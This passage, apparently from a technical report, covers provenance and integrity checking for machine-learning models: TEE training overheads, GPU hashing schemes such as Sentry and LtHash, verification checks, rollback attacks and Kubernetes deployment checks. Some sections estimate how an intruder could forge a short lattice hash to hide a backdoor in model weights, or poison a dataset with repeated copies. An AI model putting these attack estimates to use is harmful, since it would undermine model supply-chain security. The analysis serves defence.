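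A recorder's overhead can also look smaller when it is measured against a total time that includes waiting. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (2026) reports that capturing every decision of a group of AI agents that analyse plant images added under 1 per cent to "end-to-end runtime". A request on that platform can wait tens of minutes for a free GPU. If the runtime includes such waits, capture could slow the actual computing by much more than 1 per cent.

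### Training inside protected hardware

Isolation can add more overhead than all the recording. When several GPUs train one model, they exchange results at every step. A TEE protects the inside of each chip but not the wiring between chips, so the sender has to encrypt each message and the receiver has to decrypt and check it.

Asad and Grunseid measured this on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. In each pair of runs, they used the same disks, data and GPUs and changed only whether the protection was on. The times below are probably for one training step.

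| Model | Protected | Unprotected | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 15.8 s | 13.95 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 18.0 s | 14.5 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.40 s | 2.16 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts for each input. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the overhead to encrypted traffic between GPUs and found that the arithmetic was unaffected. They recommend 16-bit numbers for protected training. Engineers usually choose 8-bit numbers to save time, but 8-bit training was slower than 16-bit here even without protection, so the 24 per cent overhead may reflect this setup more than 8-bit training in general.

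A 13 per cent overhead adds almost four days to a 30-day run. The overhead could be higher for a run on many machines, since these tests covered only one. With protection on, network cards can no longer read GPU memory directly, so data bound for another machine has to pass through both machines' main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that traffic or the time needed to start and attest the protected virtual machine. Starting and attesting add little to a 30-day run, but traffic between machines recurs at every step. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the overhead looks small. Their paired method makes the results easier to trust, but an independent repeat would help.

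Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, arrived at far worse figures. On four GPUs, training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. They studied data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and the GPUs combine their corrections after each batch. The GPUs pass the corrections around a ring. For n GPUs and k exchanges in a step, the number of encryption and authentication operations is:

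operations = 4 × k × (n − 1)

GPT-2-XL needed 142 exchanges per step, or 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations on four GPUs. A small image model with 5 exchanges needed 60 operations. Combining the corrections into fewer, larger messages reduced GPT-2-XL's slowdown to about 3× on four GPUs and 1.62× on two.

These slowdowns are emulated because NVIDIA had not released a driver for protected training on several GPUs. Lee and colleagues instead wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs. Their emulation came within 16 per cent of a real protected H100, but this check used a single GPU, so it couldn't cover the traffic between GPUs that caused nearly all the slowdown. Limited memory also meant they gave GPT-2-XL only one example per batch, so the GPUs did very little computing for each exchange. The measurements on B200s are the better guide to current hardware, but they don't directly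 refute the emulation, since the two teams divided the work among GPUs differently. The formula remains useful because it explains why message size and the number of GPUs matter so much.

Figures for inference, the use of a finished model, do not carry over to training. Asad and Grunseid found an overhead of 1 to 3 per cent for well-configured inference on B200s. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays 21 to 30 per cent longer on a single H100. Software may explain part of the gap, because Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 35 to 39 per cent on one GPU before they changed the settings and patched the program that serves the model.

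If the insurer can fine-tune on one GPU, it avoids traffic between GPUs, and the overhead may be much lower than 13 per cent. The letters also contain personal details, so the insurer may want a TEE for privacy anyway. The baseline would then be a run inside the TEE without a record, and the record's measured overhead would no longer include isolation.

### A protocol for a fair measurement

A company can measure the overhead of provenance records in its own training with a few days of machine time. The steps below draw on the better-controlled experiments and are meant to fill the gaps in the others.

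1. **Fix the job.** Use the same data, model, software, machines and number of training steps each time. Choose a job whose files and GPU count are close to those of the real run, because a small model hides the cost of hashing and a single GPU hides the cost of encrypted traffic.

2. **Add one layer at a time.** Run the job with no recorder, then with event capture, then with hashing as well, then with signing, and finally inside the TEE. The first run has to take place outside the recording platform. Each difference between neighbouring runs gives one term of the formula.

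3. **Use a clock that works in every configuration.** Confidential GPUs restrict the fine-grained timers that programmers normally use, and Asad and Grunseid warn that these can return negative times. Elapsed time on an ordinary clock is safer. Record both the time per training step and the time from submitting the job to having a signed record in storage.

4. **Restart the machines and change the order.** Asad and Grunseid once measured 16 per cent on a job that really cost 2, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. Alternating runs with and without the recorder also stops a slow drift, such as a warming machine room, from counting as overhead.

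5. **Repeat often enough for the size of the effect.** A rough rule for the number of runs of each kind is n = 8 × (s ÷ d)², where s is the standard deviation of the run time and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. AIBoMGen's 100-epoch runs varied by about 2.5 per cent. At that level of noise, detecting an overhead of 1 per cent takes 50 runs of each kind, and detecting 0.17 per cent takes about 1,800. Nobody can repeat a 30-day run 50 times, but a team can switch the recorder on and off for alternate blocks of a thousand steps within one run, and time the hashing and signing directly.

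6. **Vary what ought to matter.** Double the size of the dataset, the size of the model, the frequency of checkpoints and the number of machines, one at a time. Two or three points for each will show whether a cost is fixed or grows.

7. **Report more than a percentage.** Readers need the baseline, the actual seconds and the spread between runs. They also need the extra memory and processor time, the size of the record, and how long an event waits before it leaves the training machine.

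8. **Check that the recorder did its job.** A recorder that drops events under load will look fast. Count the events that the run should have produced and compare the total with the database. Then change one letter and one checkpoint on purpose, and confirm that the digests no longer match.

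## Hashing large models and datasets quickly

An ordinary hash function can use only one processor core per file, however many the machine has. To spread the work over many cores or a GPU, a program must build the digest differently, and some ways of doing this make forgery easier than others.

### From a chain to a tree

SHA-256 pads a file to a multiple of 64 bytes and splits it into 64-byte blocks. A compression function combines the first block with a fixed starting value and returns 32 bytes. It then combines those 32 bytes with the second block, and so on through the file. The last output is the digest. Cryptographers call this the Merkle–Damgård construction. Because each step needs the previous output, no core can start on block 1,000 until block 999 is finished. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, takes 34 seconds to save and up to 26 seconds to hash,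 depending on the hash function.

A Merkle tree lets a program hash each block of a file without waiting for the previous one. Atlas uses this structure for the entries in its log, and it works for file blocks too. Suppose a model has four blocks, with toy digests of 268, 415, 702 and 139. To combine two digests, the program multiplies the left one by 31, adds the right one and keeps the last three digits of the result.

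| Value | Original model | After a change to block 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 268 | 268 |
| Block 2 | 415 | 415 |
| Block 3 | 702 | 596 |
| Block 4 | 139 | 139 |
| Blocks 1 and 2 combined | 723 | 723 |
| Blocks 3 and 4 combined | 901 | 615 |
| Root | 314 | 028 |

Four cores can hash the four blocks at once. Combining the results is quick because the digests are 32 or 64 bytes long, while a block in Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry system is 8,192 bytes.

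Updating the hash also takes little computation. When block 3 changes, the program recomputes three values and never reads the other blocks. A 140 GB model has about 17 million blocks of Sentry's size, so updating the hash after one block changes takes one block hash and about 25 combinations. SHA-256 would have to reread all the data after the changed block.

However, the program has to keep the whole tree, as *A New Paradigm for Collision-Free Hashing* (Bellare and Micciancio, 1997) pointed out. For the 140 GB model, that means storing about 1.1 GB of 32-byte digests. A team that kept only the root would have to hash every block again.

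A Merkle root also differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file, even if the tree uses SHA-256 throughout. To reproduce the root, the recipient has to cut the file into the same blocks as the signer did. Sigstore's model-signing library can detect the signer's hashing settings automatically during verification.

### Adding digests together

Bellare and Micciancio wanted a hash that a program could update from the old digest alone. Their solution was to hash every block separately and combine the results with simple arithmetic. One version, the lattice hash or LtHash, turns each block into a list of n numbers, each d bits long, and adds the lists:

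LtHash(M₁, ..., Mₖ) = h(M₁) + ... + h(Mₖ), calculated modulo 2^d

M₁ to Mₖ are the blocks, and h is an ordinary hash function. The program adds the lists position by position and drops any carry.

In a toy version with decimal digits, three claims letters might have the lists (7, 2, 9), (5, 5, 1) and (4, 8, 3). Adding them position by position and dropping the carries gives (6, 5, 3). If the team corrects the second letter and its list becomes (1, 9, 6), the program subtracts the old list from the total and adds the new one, which gives (2, 9, 8), without needing to read the first or third letter.

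Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes how the company uses homomorphic hashing to check changes to a configuration database, which it sends through chains of servers that might alter them. Each server updates its hash of the database for each change and compares the result with the one the central distributor signed.

The multiset hash from Waterloo and Aalto belongs to the same family as LtHash but multiplies digests instead of adding them, which is slower. Combining digests with XOR, which compares them bit by bit, would be simpler than either, but Bellare and Micciancio showed that a forger can defeat it by solving linear equations.

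### Checking shuffled training data

Sentry uses lattice hashing for datasets because it computes a sum, which is the same regardless of the order in which training reads the data. The product in the multiset hash is also independent of order.

Suppose the insurer adds 10,000 letters from a partner firm to its own 40,000, and each company has signed the lattice hash of its own letters. A batch of 32 letters may contain some from both companies. Sentry sorts the batch by source, hashes each letter and adds the result to that source's running total. After the last batch, it compares both totals with the signed hashes. For images, it hashes the raw data before any cropping or rotation, because those steps change the bytes.

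The comparison comes after the model has trained on the whole dataset, so the team needs an earlier checkpoint to return to if the digests don't match. The combined digest also does not show which sample changed. Storing a separate digest for each sample would show that, but Gan and Ghodsi calculate that it would add 5 to 6.5 per cent to the size of their two test datasets.

Labels may be a bigger gap. Gan and Ghodsi describe an image's digest as covering the image itself, with the label in a separate field. If the insurer's system worked this way, someone could change "urgent" to "routine" without changing the sum. Hashing each letter together with its label would expose the change.

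### What Sentry gained

Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation GPU with five models of 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Each GPU thread hashes one block, and threads then combine the digests in pairs. The baseline hashed each model in sequence on a 64-core AMD CPU.

PyTorch scatters a model's tensors, the arrays that hold its weights, across GPU memory. Sentry's "coalesced" version first copies them into one continuous stretch. Its "per-layer" version builds a tree for each tensor and then combines the roots. The "in-place" version leaves the tensors where they are, and each thread finds the start of its block in a lookup table.

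In-place hashing was the fastest in most tests, ranging from 11 times the baseline speed for GPT2 with SHA-256 to 269 times for GPT2-XL with SHA-3. SHA-256 gained least because modern Intel and AMD processors have built-in instructions for it, which make the baseline fast. A big speedup can therefore reflect a slow baseline as much as a fast GPU. Across all versions and models, SHA-256 ran at 1.1 to 30 times the baseline speed on this GPU. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, it reached 52 times for GPT2-XL.

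Gan and Ghodsi plot the running times but don't list them in the text. If the 26 seconds for GPT2-XL refers to SHA-3, a 269-fold speedup would cut that to about a tenth of a second, a throughput of roughly 65 to 90 GB a second.

The versions differ more in memory than in speed. These are their figures for the memory that hashing needs on top of the model itself:

| Model | Tensors | Parameters (millions) | Size (MB) | In-place (MB) | Per-layer (MB) | Coalesced (MB) |
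|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 932 | 60 | 270 | 4 | 2 | 270 |
| BERT | 199 | 109 | 538 | 4 | 4 | 538 |
| GPT2 | 149 | 124 | 1,077 | 6 | 8 | 1,077 |
| VGG19 | 38 | 143 | 1,077 | 6 | 8 | 1,077 |
| GPT2-XL | 581 | 1,610 | 8,623 | 54 | 54 | 8,623 |

The coalesced version doubles the memory requirement. A 30 GB model fits in the A6000's 48 GB of memory, but there isn't room for a second copy. The signer and the recipient also have to use the same version, because the two versions will usually produce different roots from the same weights. The coalesced version joins the tensors before cutting them into blocks, while the in-place version cuts each tensor separately.

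Gan and Ghodsi tested dataset authentication on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and Hellaswag, a set of sentence-completion questions. At a batch size of 32, authentication took 13 per cent of the time Sentry's pipeline needed to load and prepare CIFAR-10, compared with 41 per cent on the CPU. For Hellaswag, it took 5 per cent, compared with 76 per cent on the CPU. These are percentages of data preparation time, which excludes training.

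Sentry's pipeline also prepares the data on the GPU, so the two pipelines differ in more than hashing. Sentry's whole pipeline ran up to 27 times as fast as the other for the pictures and 10 times as fast for the text. Increasing the number of data sources from 1 to 128 added only 15 per cent to the authentication time.

Gan and Ghodsi write that at a batch size of 512, authentication "falls to just" 15 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 7 per cent for Hellaswag. This is hard to interpret because Sentry's shares at the smaller batch size were already lower, at 13 and 5 per cent. The batch-512 figures may belong to the CPU pipeline, in which case larger batches would remove much of the problem that Sentry solves.

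### A digest for every layer

Per-layer hashing was usually the slowest version because it gives the GPU less to do at once. ResNet152 took longer than VGG19, which has 2.4 times as many parameters, because Sentry had to build 932 trees for ResNet152 and 38 for VGG19. With lattice hashing, Sentry can add the digests of small layers to the total while it is still hashing large ones, which made the per-layer version 5 to 41 per cent faster.

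The slower version can show whether a particular part of a model has changed, which a single digest can't. Suppose the insurer's training firm agrees to fine-tune only the last few layers of the base model and freeze the rest. The insurer can compare the digests of the frozen layers with those of the base model it chose. If the firm started from a cheaper model, the digests won't match. This comparison doesn't work if the firm fine-tunes every layer, because every digest changes.

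Storing and signing the extra digests takes little space or time. A signed record with one digest is 558 bytes, and signing it on the GPU took about 9 milliseconds. With a digest for each of ResNet152's tensors, the record grew to about 294 KB, or 0.11 per cent of the model's size, and signing took 38 milliseconds. Sigstore's documentation mentions hashing individual tensors as a possible future feature of its library.

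### A fairer CPU baseline

Gan and Ghodsi's baseline, which they call "naive" Sigstore signing, hashed in sequence and so left nearly all of the processor's 64 cores idle. The baseline did not use the library's parallel mode, which hashes the pieces of a large file at the same time. Sigstore's documentation describes this mode as "much faster" but gives no figure.

If all 64 cores worked perfectly in parallel, the CPU would be 64 times as fast. The GPU's 269-fold lead for SHA-3 would shrink to about 4-fold, and for SHA-256, where the A6000 was at most 30 times as fast, the CPU would be faster. Real processors fall short of this because the cores share the same memory.

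The size of the pieces also affects speed. Split into one-gigabyte pieces, GPT2-XL yields at most nine, which can use only nine cores, so the GPU could still be up to three times as fast for SHA-256. ResNet152 fits into a single piece and gains nothing. A 140 GB model yields 140 pieces, enough for every core. Sigstore's library also supports BLAKE3, a newer hash function whose built-in tree structure lets a program hash even a single file on many cores.

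Besides being faster, hashing on the GPU can avoid sending the data through the CPU, because NVIDIA's GPUDirect can load a model from disk straight into GPU memory. This is probably the best argument for Sentry, but its timings don't test it because Gan and Ghodsi ran GPUDirect in a compatibility mode that passes the data through the CPU's memory anyway.

### Why 64 bytes may be too short for a sum

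Sentry's lattice hash has 32 numbers of 16 bits each, or 64 bytes. Gan and Ghodsi write that they follow Folly, a software library from Facebook (now Meta), but Facebook's lattice hash has 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each, or 2 KB. The code in Meta (2025) rejects any version with fewer than 1,000 numbers. According to its comments, the 1,024-number version has "over 200 bits of security", meaning that a forger would need more than 2²⁰⁰ steps.

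For an ordinary hash function, 64 bytes is plenty. Sums are weaker because a forger can vary many blocks at once and look for a combination that adds up to the right total. Maitin-Shepard, Tibouchi and Aranha (2016), in *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash*, estimate what the best known attack of this kind leaves of an n-bit sum:

security in bits ≈ 2 × √n

Facebook's sum has 16,384 bits, so the rule gives 256 bits of security, in line with Meta's comment. Sentry's sum has 512 bits, which gives about 45 bits of security. Breaking it would take about 35 trillion steps, or about ten hours at an assumed billion steps a second.

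The estimate is rough because Maitin-Shepard and colleagues state the rule for one long sum, not for 32 short ones, and a step may take longer than a billionth of a second. But even if the attack took a thousand times as long, 400 GPUs could still finish it in about a day. The attack works best when the sum has many items to vary, and GPT2-XL has around a million blocks.

An intruder at the model hub could hide a backdoor by changing the weights they needed, then adjusting the last decimal places of many others until the total matched the signed one. Maitin-Shepard and colleagues note that, for sums like these, matching a given total is no harder than finding any two inputs with the same total. The intruder therefore wouldn't need the publisher's help.

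Sentry's Merkle trees do not have this weakness, so a team can use those for models. For shuffled datasets, the team could lengthen the sum to 2 KB. BLAKE2b, the hash function that Sentry uses here, produces at most 64 bytes at a time, so the longer sum would need roughly 50 per cent more hashing for each block of a model and more than twice as much for a CIFAR-10 picture. Gan and Ghodsi found that lattice hashing ran 5 to 500 times faster on the GPU than on a CPU, but they measured this with the shorter sum.

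Maitin-Shepard and colleagues propose a third option, which adds points on an elliptic curve instead of lists of numbers. Its digest needs only about 256 bits for 128 bits of security, and in 2016 it could process over three million short items a second on one desktop processor. Adding up the digests of 50,000 letters would take about 0.02 seconds.

Repeated and reordered items need separate protection. According to *lthash-rs 1.0.1*, documentation for another LtHash program, adding the same item 2¹⁶ times to a 16-bit version produces a collision because each number wraps around to its starting value. An attacker could therefore add 65,536 copies of one poisoned web page to a large dataset without changing its sum.

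Fewer copies can also work. Maitin-Shepard and colleagues calculate that if items may repeat, an easy computation on 230 different items finds a collision for a single 1,600-bit sum, which is three times as long as Sentry's.

The usual remedy, which the Waterloo system also uses, is to include each item's position in its hash. Gan and Ghodsi write that they do this for the blocks of a model, but their pseudocode for per-layer hashing adds the layer's number instead of the block's. Software that followed the pseudocode literally would not detect a swap of two blocks within a layer. Their description of dataset hashing doesn't mention a position number for individual samples, and copies are most dangerous in datasets.

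### Intel's design for hashing on the GPU

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a similar system from Intel Labs, where the two also worked on Atlas. The system computes SHA-256 or SHA-384 hashes on the GPU, arranges them in a Merkle tree, and is meant to support GPUs from several makers. Spoczynski and Melara also plan to link the GPU to a virtual machine protected by TDX, so that the same hardware evidence covers both the hashing and the model, but this requires future hardware.

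They claim a delay of under a millisecond per gigabyte. The paper has a heading for performance results with nothing beneath it, and its later discussion of scaling describes trends without timings. The claim is better read as a design goal, which other figures can put in perspective:

| Task | GB per second | Time for 1 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing, as Spoczynski and Melara claim | over 1,000 | under 1 ms |
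| Reading the memory of a top-end GPU | 3,000 | 0.3 ms |
| Reading the memory of Sentry's RTX A6000 | 768 | 1.3 ms |
| Hashing GPT2-XL with Sentry, inferred from its speedup | 65 to 90 | 11 to 15 ms |
| Moving data to the GPU over PCIe 5.0, at the rate they cite | 32 | 31 ms |

PCIe connects the main processor to the GPU. Sending a model over it takes 31 milliseconds per gigabyte, and the GPU can't finish hashing the model until the transfer is done. A full-width PCIe 5.0 link has about twice the transfer rate shown in the table, but still takes about 16 milliseconds per gigabyte.

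The claim is therefore possible only if the model is already in the memory of a very fast GPU and the GPU can compute the hash as fast as it reads the data. Spoczynski and Melara expect memory to be the limit and count about 64 operations for each 64-byte block of SHA-256. But each of those operations takes about two dozen machine instructions, so arithmetic may well be the limit instead.

Their CPU figures are inconsistent. They write that hashing a 100 GB model with SHA-256 can take several minutes, but elsewhere they estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each. At the second rate, 1.4 to 2.8 GB a second, the 100 GB model would take 36 to 72 seconds on one core.

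The sample code also does not fully implement the design. It reads the model file into ordinary memory and hashes it on the GPU. PyTorch then opens the file again to load the model, so someone could swap the file in between. The Python version marks the model as verified as soon as it has a hash, before comparing that hash with anything. It checks signatures only if the user supplies keys.

For many users, the disk's read speed will limit how fast they can load and hash a file. Hashing adds almost nothing to the loading time if the program hashes each piece as it arrives. If each core hashes 1 GB a second, five cores can keep up with a drive that reads 5 GB a second. The insurer, which loads one model when its claims service starts, could do that on an ordinary server.

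## Verifying a model before it is used

Signatures and records protect the insurer only if somebody checks them before the model sorts its first letter. Suppose the claims department receives version 2 of the model as a folder with a signed manifest, a signed AIBOM, and attestations for the two steps that produced it. Every check compares what arrived with something the department already expects, so the department should write its expectations down first:

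```
model          claims-triage, version 2
signer         the model team's account, through the company login
steps          remove duplicates (data team), then fine-tune (model team)
files          exactly those in the manifest
log entry      required
on any error   refuse to load the model
```

The department should get these details from the model team directly, not from the folder, which an attacker may have altered.

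### Seven checks in order

The program should check the record's signature, and reject a bad one, before it hashes gigabytes of weights. The record is useful only once the department knows who wrote it, and hashing takes far longer than the other checks.

1. The signature is valid. If it isn't, the program should stop, because an attacker may have written everything in the record.

2. The signer is the expected one. Anybody can make a valid signature with a key of their own, so a program that reports only "signature valid" has told the department very little.

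3. The record has the right structure. The model team may also have signed a statement about a test score, which lists no files. A careless program that looked for mismatched files in that statement would find none and report success.

4. Every file matches its digest. This check exposes changed files, and also a hub that serves one model with another model's signature, which Spoczynski and colleagues include among the threats to Atlas. An honest quantised copy fails here too and needs a different kind of check.

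5. No file is missing or extra. A program that only works through the manifest never looks at a file that isn't on it. An attacker could add an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and some loading programs would pick it up by its name.

6. The steps follow the expected order. In-toto lets a project's owner write a "layout", which lists the required steps, who may carry out each one, and which outputs must become which inputs. OpenSSF (2023) describes a similar arrangement for ordinary software, called SBOMit, which combines signed metadata about every step with a policy on the steps required. A skipped step then shows up as a gap.

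7. The log entry exists. With Sigstore's short-lived certificates, the program has to look at the log while it checks the signature, because the time of the entry helps show that the certificate was still valid when the signer used it.

This is what happens to the claims model when somebody changes one thing:

| What somebody changes | What fails |
|---|---|
| An urgency label in the stored letters, after training | The dataset's digest, but only if somebody hashes the letters; the model passes every check |
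| An urgency label between cleaning and fine-tuning | The order of steps, because the data that entered fine-tuning is not the data that cleaning produced |
| The weights | The digest of model.safetensors |
| The configuration file | The digest of config.json, if the manifest lists it |
| The accuracy in the AIBOM, from 81 to 91 per cent | The signature on the AIBOM; the model's own signature still passes |
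| The signature, by deleting or damaging it | The signature check, if the department refuses unsigned models |
| The signature, by substituting the attacker's own | The expected signer |
| The whole folder, by substituting version 1 with its original signature | None of the seven; only a comparison with the expected version |

An attacker who replaces the weights can also write the new digest into the manifest so that the files match, but the signature check then fails. If they sign the edited manifest with their own key, the signature is valid but the signer is wrong. To pass both checks, they have to take over the model team's account.

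### An old version with a genuine signature

Suppose version 1 marked letters about burst pipes as routine, and the team released version 2 to correct this. An intruder who controls the storage can put the version 1 folder back. Its signature, signer, digests and log entry are genuine because the team did sign that model. Kliukovkin calls this a rollback or freeze attack, terms he takes from The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates. He also warns that an intruder could substitute a different model from the same signer, such as one the insurer uses to sort job applications.

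The department can defend itself by recording the digest of the one release it will accept, which is called pinning. A model is a folder of files, so Kliukovkin defines the pin over the list of file digests. Pinning exposes any substitution, including replacement with an old version, but somebody has to update the pin for every release.

A looser rule accepts any model from the right signer if its name is claims-triage and its version is at least 2. The version has to be in the signed statement, because an attacker can change a version that appears only in a folder name. Kliukovkin's proposed policy for KServe, a model-serving system, checks the name and, if available, the version.

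A department that doesn't know about version 2 will still accept version 1 under either rule, so an attacker can withhold the new release and keep serving the old one. The Update Framework gives signed metadata an expiry date so that a verifier can detect a problem if it has received nothing new for, say, a week. Kliukovkin lists freshness as an open question for model serving.

### AIBoMGen's four endpoints

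AIBoMGen, the training platform from Ghent, has four endpoints for verification. An endpoint is a web address where a program sends files and gets back a result. Suppose the department uses these endpoints to check the small model that predicts which claims need an inspector.

| Endpoint | What the department uploads | What the platform checks |
|---|---|---|
| AIBOM and link | The signed AIBOM | Its format and signature, and the in-toto link it refers to |
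| Link alone | The link | Its signatures, the layout and the rules for inputs and outputs |
| One file | The link and a file | The file's digest against the one in the link |
| Everything in storage | The link | The digests of all listed files in the platform's own storage |

Vandendriessche and colleagues expect a verifier to use the AIBOM check to decide whether to trust a model, and they treat checking the files as optional. But checking the files is essential for detecting tampering, because the AIBOM check, as they describe it, hashes none of the training files. If somebody swapped trained.keras on the department's server, the AIBOM check would still pass. So would the storage check, because the platform's copy would be intact. Only the single-file check examines the copy that the department is about to run.

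That check may also have a gap. The paper describes it as comparing a file with the uploaded link, and mentions no signature check at that point. If there is none, an attacker could supply a backdoored model with a link made to match it, and the model would pass. The department should verify the link's signature first, then check every file against that same link.

The platform signs every customer's records with one key, so a genuine record from another customer's job would pass the signature check, as would one from the insurer's own job last year. The department therefore has to compare the digests of the claims table and the settings with those it expects. It also can't look for a log entry, because the platform has not yet adopted Sigstore and its log.

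### Checking without the platform's help

The department can run most of these checks on its own computer, because the records use open formats, the platform shares its public key, and any computer can calculate a SHA-256 digest. Running them locally also avoids uploading a large or confidential file.

The greater benefit of a local check is independence from AIBoMGen's operator, who both signs the records and runs the service that checks them. An intruder who took over the web interface without obtaining the signing key could make every endpoint report success. A local check would still expose a forged record, provided the department had obtained the public key earlier or by another route. It would also keep working if the platform closed.

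A local check cannot expose an operator who signs a false account of the training, since the signature is genuine and the digests match. But if the insurer and a regulator both published the digests they had checked, they might discover that the operator had given them different records for the same job. Atlas's designers assume that verifiers will publish a record of their evaluations.

### How well AIBoMGen detects changes

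Vandendriessche and colleagues claim in their abstract that AIBoMGen "reliably detects unauthorized modifications to all artifacts". In their security evaluation, they argue for this from the platform's design, explaining for each type of threat what an attacker might try and which safeguard applies. They measured time and storage, but they don't report how many files they altered, how many alterations the platform caught, or how often it rejected an untouched file.

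They also published notebooks and results on Zenodo, a research archive. In the paper, they describe the notebooks as a way to submit training jobs and cite no tamper test from them. In *De “voedingswaarde” van AI*, a Dutch-language article for general readers about his 2025 thesis, Vandendriessche writes that the records stayed reliable despite attempts to manipulate the system. He doesn't describe the attempts or say how many there were.

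Part of the claim is believable without a test, because changing one byte of a file after the worker has hashed it will change the SHA-256 digest. A failure is more likely to come from the software around the hash function, such as an endpoint that skips a file, treats an error as a pass or accepts an unsigned link. Finding these faults requires testing the system with deliberate tampering.

A convincing test would alter, delete, rename and add files of every type, and try old records and forged links. If testers make n random alterations and the system misses none, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses less than a fraction of about 3 ÷ n of such alterations. That limit is about 10 per cent for 30 alterations and 1 per cent for 300.

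The test should also include many untouched jobs, to count false alarms. These will often come from harmless changes, such as a program reformatting an AIBOM or converting the line endings in a settings file, which change the bytes but not the meaning. Staff who see a few false alarms may begin to ignore alarms, including real ones.

The phrase "all artifacts" is too broad. The paper acknowledges that a poisoned dataset in a valid format will evade detection, and that an attacker who escapes from the container could corrupt the job. The worker also hashes its inputs only after training, so someone could alter them before then. The evidence supports only the claim that a verifier can detect changes made after the worker hashed the files, as long as the verifier checks those files and nobody has stolen the platform's key.

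### Checking at deployment

The department could run the seven checks by hand for one model on one server. But a busy service starts new copies whenever demand rises, often with nobody watching, so the software that starts them has to run the checks. In his July 2026 study, Kliukovkin examined where those checks can run in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines.

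Kubernetes starts containers in groups called pods. Before it accepts a request for a new pod, an admission check can approve or refuse it. Whether this check can vouch for the model depends on how the model arrives:

| How the model arrives | What fetches it | Can an admission check cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| In a container image that runs beside the model server | The software that runs containers | Yes |
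| In a container image that appears to the server as a read-only folder | Kubernetes' own agent on the machine | Yes |
| In a container image that KServe unpacks | KServe's downloader | No |
| As loose files from cloud storage or a model hub | KServe's downloader | No |

If a container image passes the admission check, the request can name it by its digest, and Kubernetes then fetches exactly that image. KServe downloads the model only after admission, and by then an address that led to version 2 during the check may lead to something else.

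Whether a "yes" can be trusted depends on how the request names the image. NVIDIA's *supply chain verification*, a guide for users of its containers, warns that somebody can point a tag, a readable label such as a version number, at a different image. It tells users to convert the tag into a digest and verify the digest. Kliukovkin writes that current admission tools need custom configuration to find an image that a pod uses as a folder.

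Loose files are the most common arrangement, according to Kliukovkin, and no admission check can cover them. His proposed check in KServe's downloader would, because the downloader handles every byte. Until KServe adopts it, checks on loose files remain manual, and he gives no figure for how many organisations carry them out. The Sigstore component that Red Hat ships works only in pods that staff have labelled, so an unlabelled pod starts unchecked.

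His proposal has two modes. In "enforce" mode, the pod doesn't start if anything goes wrong, including when the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. It has to be this strict because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. The strictness also lets that attacker stop the service by damaging a file, but Kliukovkin considers this better than running an unverified model. The insurer would need clerks to sort letters by hand while the service was down.

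In "warn" mode, the pod starts anyway and KServe reports the problem. Kliukovkin intends this as a temporary setting for organisations with many unsigned models, and stresses that it provides no protection. A company could move one team at a time to "enforce", but only central administrators should be able to change the setting, so that a team in a hurry can't turn the check off.

### What checking adds to start-up time

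Kliukovkin timed the hashing on a cloud machine, using files of two sizes that match models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to the download time. Hashing afterwards added 7 per cent for the 14 GB model and 53 per cent, or almost 20 minutes, for the 140 GB model. The smaller model still fitted in the machine's 32 GB of memory after the download, but the larger one did not, so the program had to read it from disk again.

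The percentages depend on the disk being slow, with a limit of about 130 MB a second. The second pass over the larger model ran at about 118 MB a second, so it spent most of its time waiting for the disk, and a faster disk would shorten it. On a connection that delivers several gigabytes a second, hashing on one processor core would slow the download, and the program would have to spread the work over several cores.

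These times don't include the signature check, which Kliukovkin has not yet measured. The check's duration doesn't depend on the size of the model, but the check can involve requests to Sigstore's servers. In "enforce" mode, the pod would not start if the check needed those servers and couldn't reach them.

Deciding whether to verify a model at every start is harder when the machine keeps a local copy. When a machine already held the 140 GB model as a container image, a new pod could answer its first request in 11.7 seconds, compared with about 41 minutes for a fresh download from cloud storage. Rehashing the local copy at every start would take roughly 20 minutes on the same disk and cancel most of the benefit. Kliukovkin avoids this problem by assuming in the threat model that the machine is trustworthy. The insurer could make that assumption more safely about its own servers than about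 an outside firm's.

### Between the check and the load

A passed check applies only to the bytes the program read at that moment. Suppose the downloader finishes checking the folder at 9:20 and the model server opens it at 9:21. In between, another container in the same pod with write access to the folder could change the prompt template. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

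KServe gives the model server read-only access to the folder, but this doesn't restrict other containers. The gap can also last much longer than a minute. If the server alone crashes and restarts, Kubernetes doesn't run the downloader again, so the server may load files that the downloader checked weeks earlier.

A program can close the gap by reading each file once and using the same bytes that it hashed:

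```
data = read("triage.py")
if sha256(data) != expected_digest:
    stop
run(data)
```

If the last line reopened triage.py by name, the gap would return. Intel's sample code for hashing on the GPU has this fault, but Laminator avoids it.

Weights are often too large to hold in ordinary memory at once. If the manifest has a digest for each gigabyte, the program can check each piece and send it to the GPU before reading the next. If there is only one digest for the whole file, the program can load the weights as it hashes them but must not answer any requests until the final digest matches. Program files need a complete check before they run, because malicious code could turn off the remaining checks.

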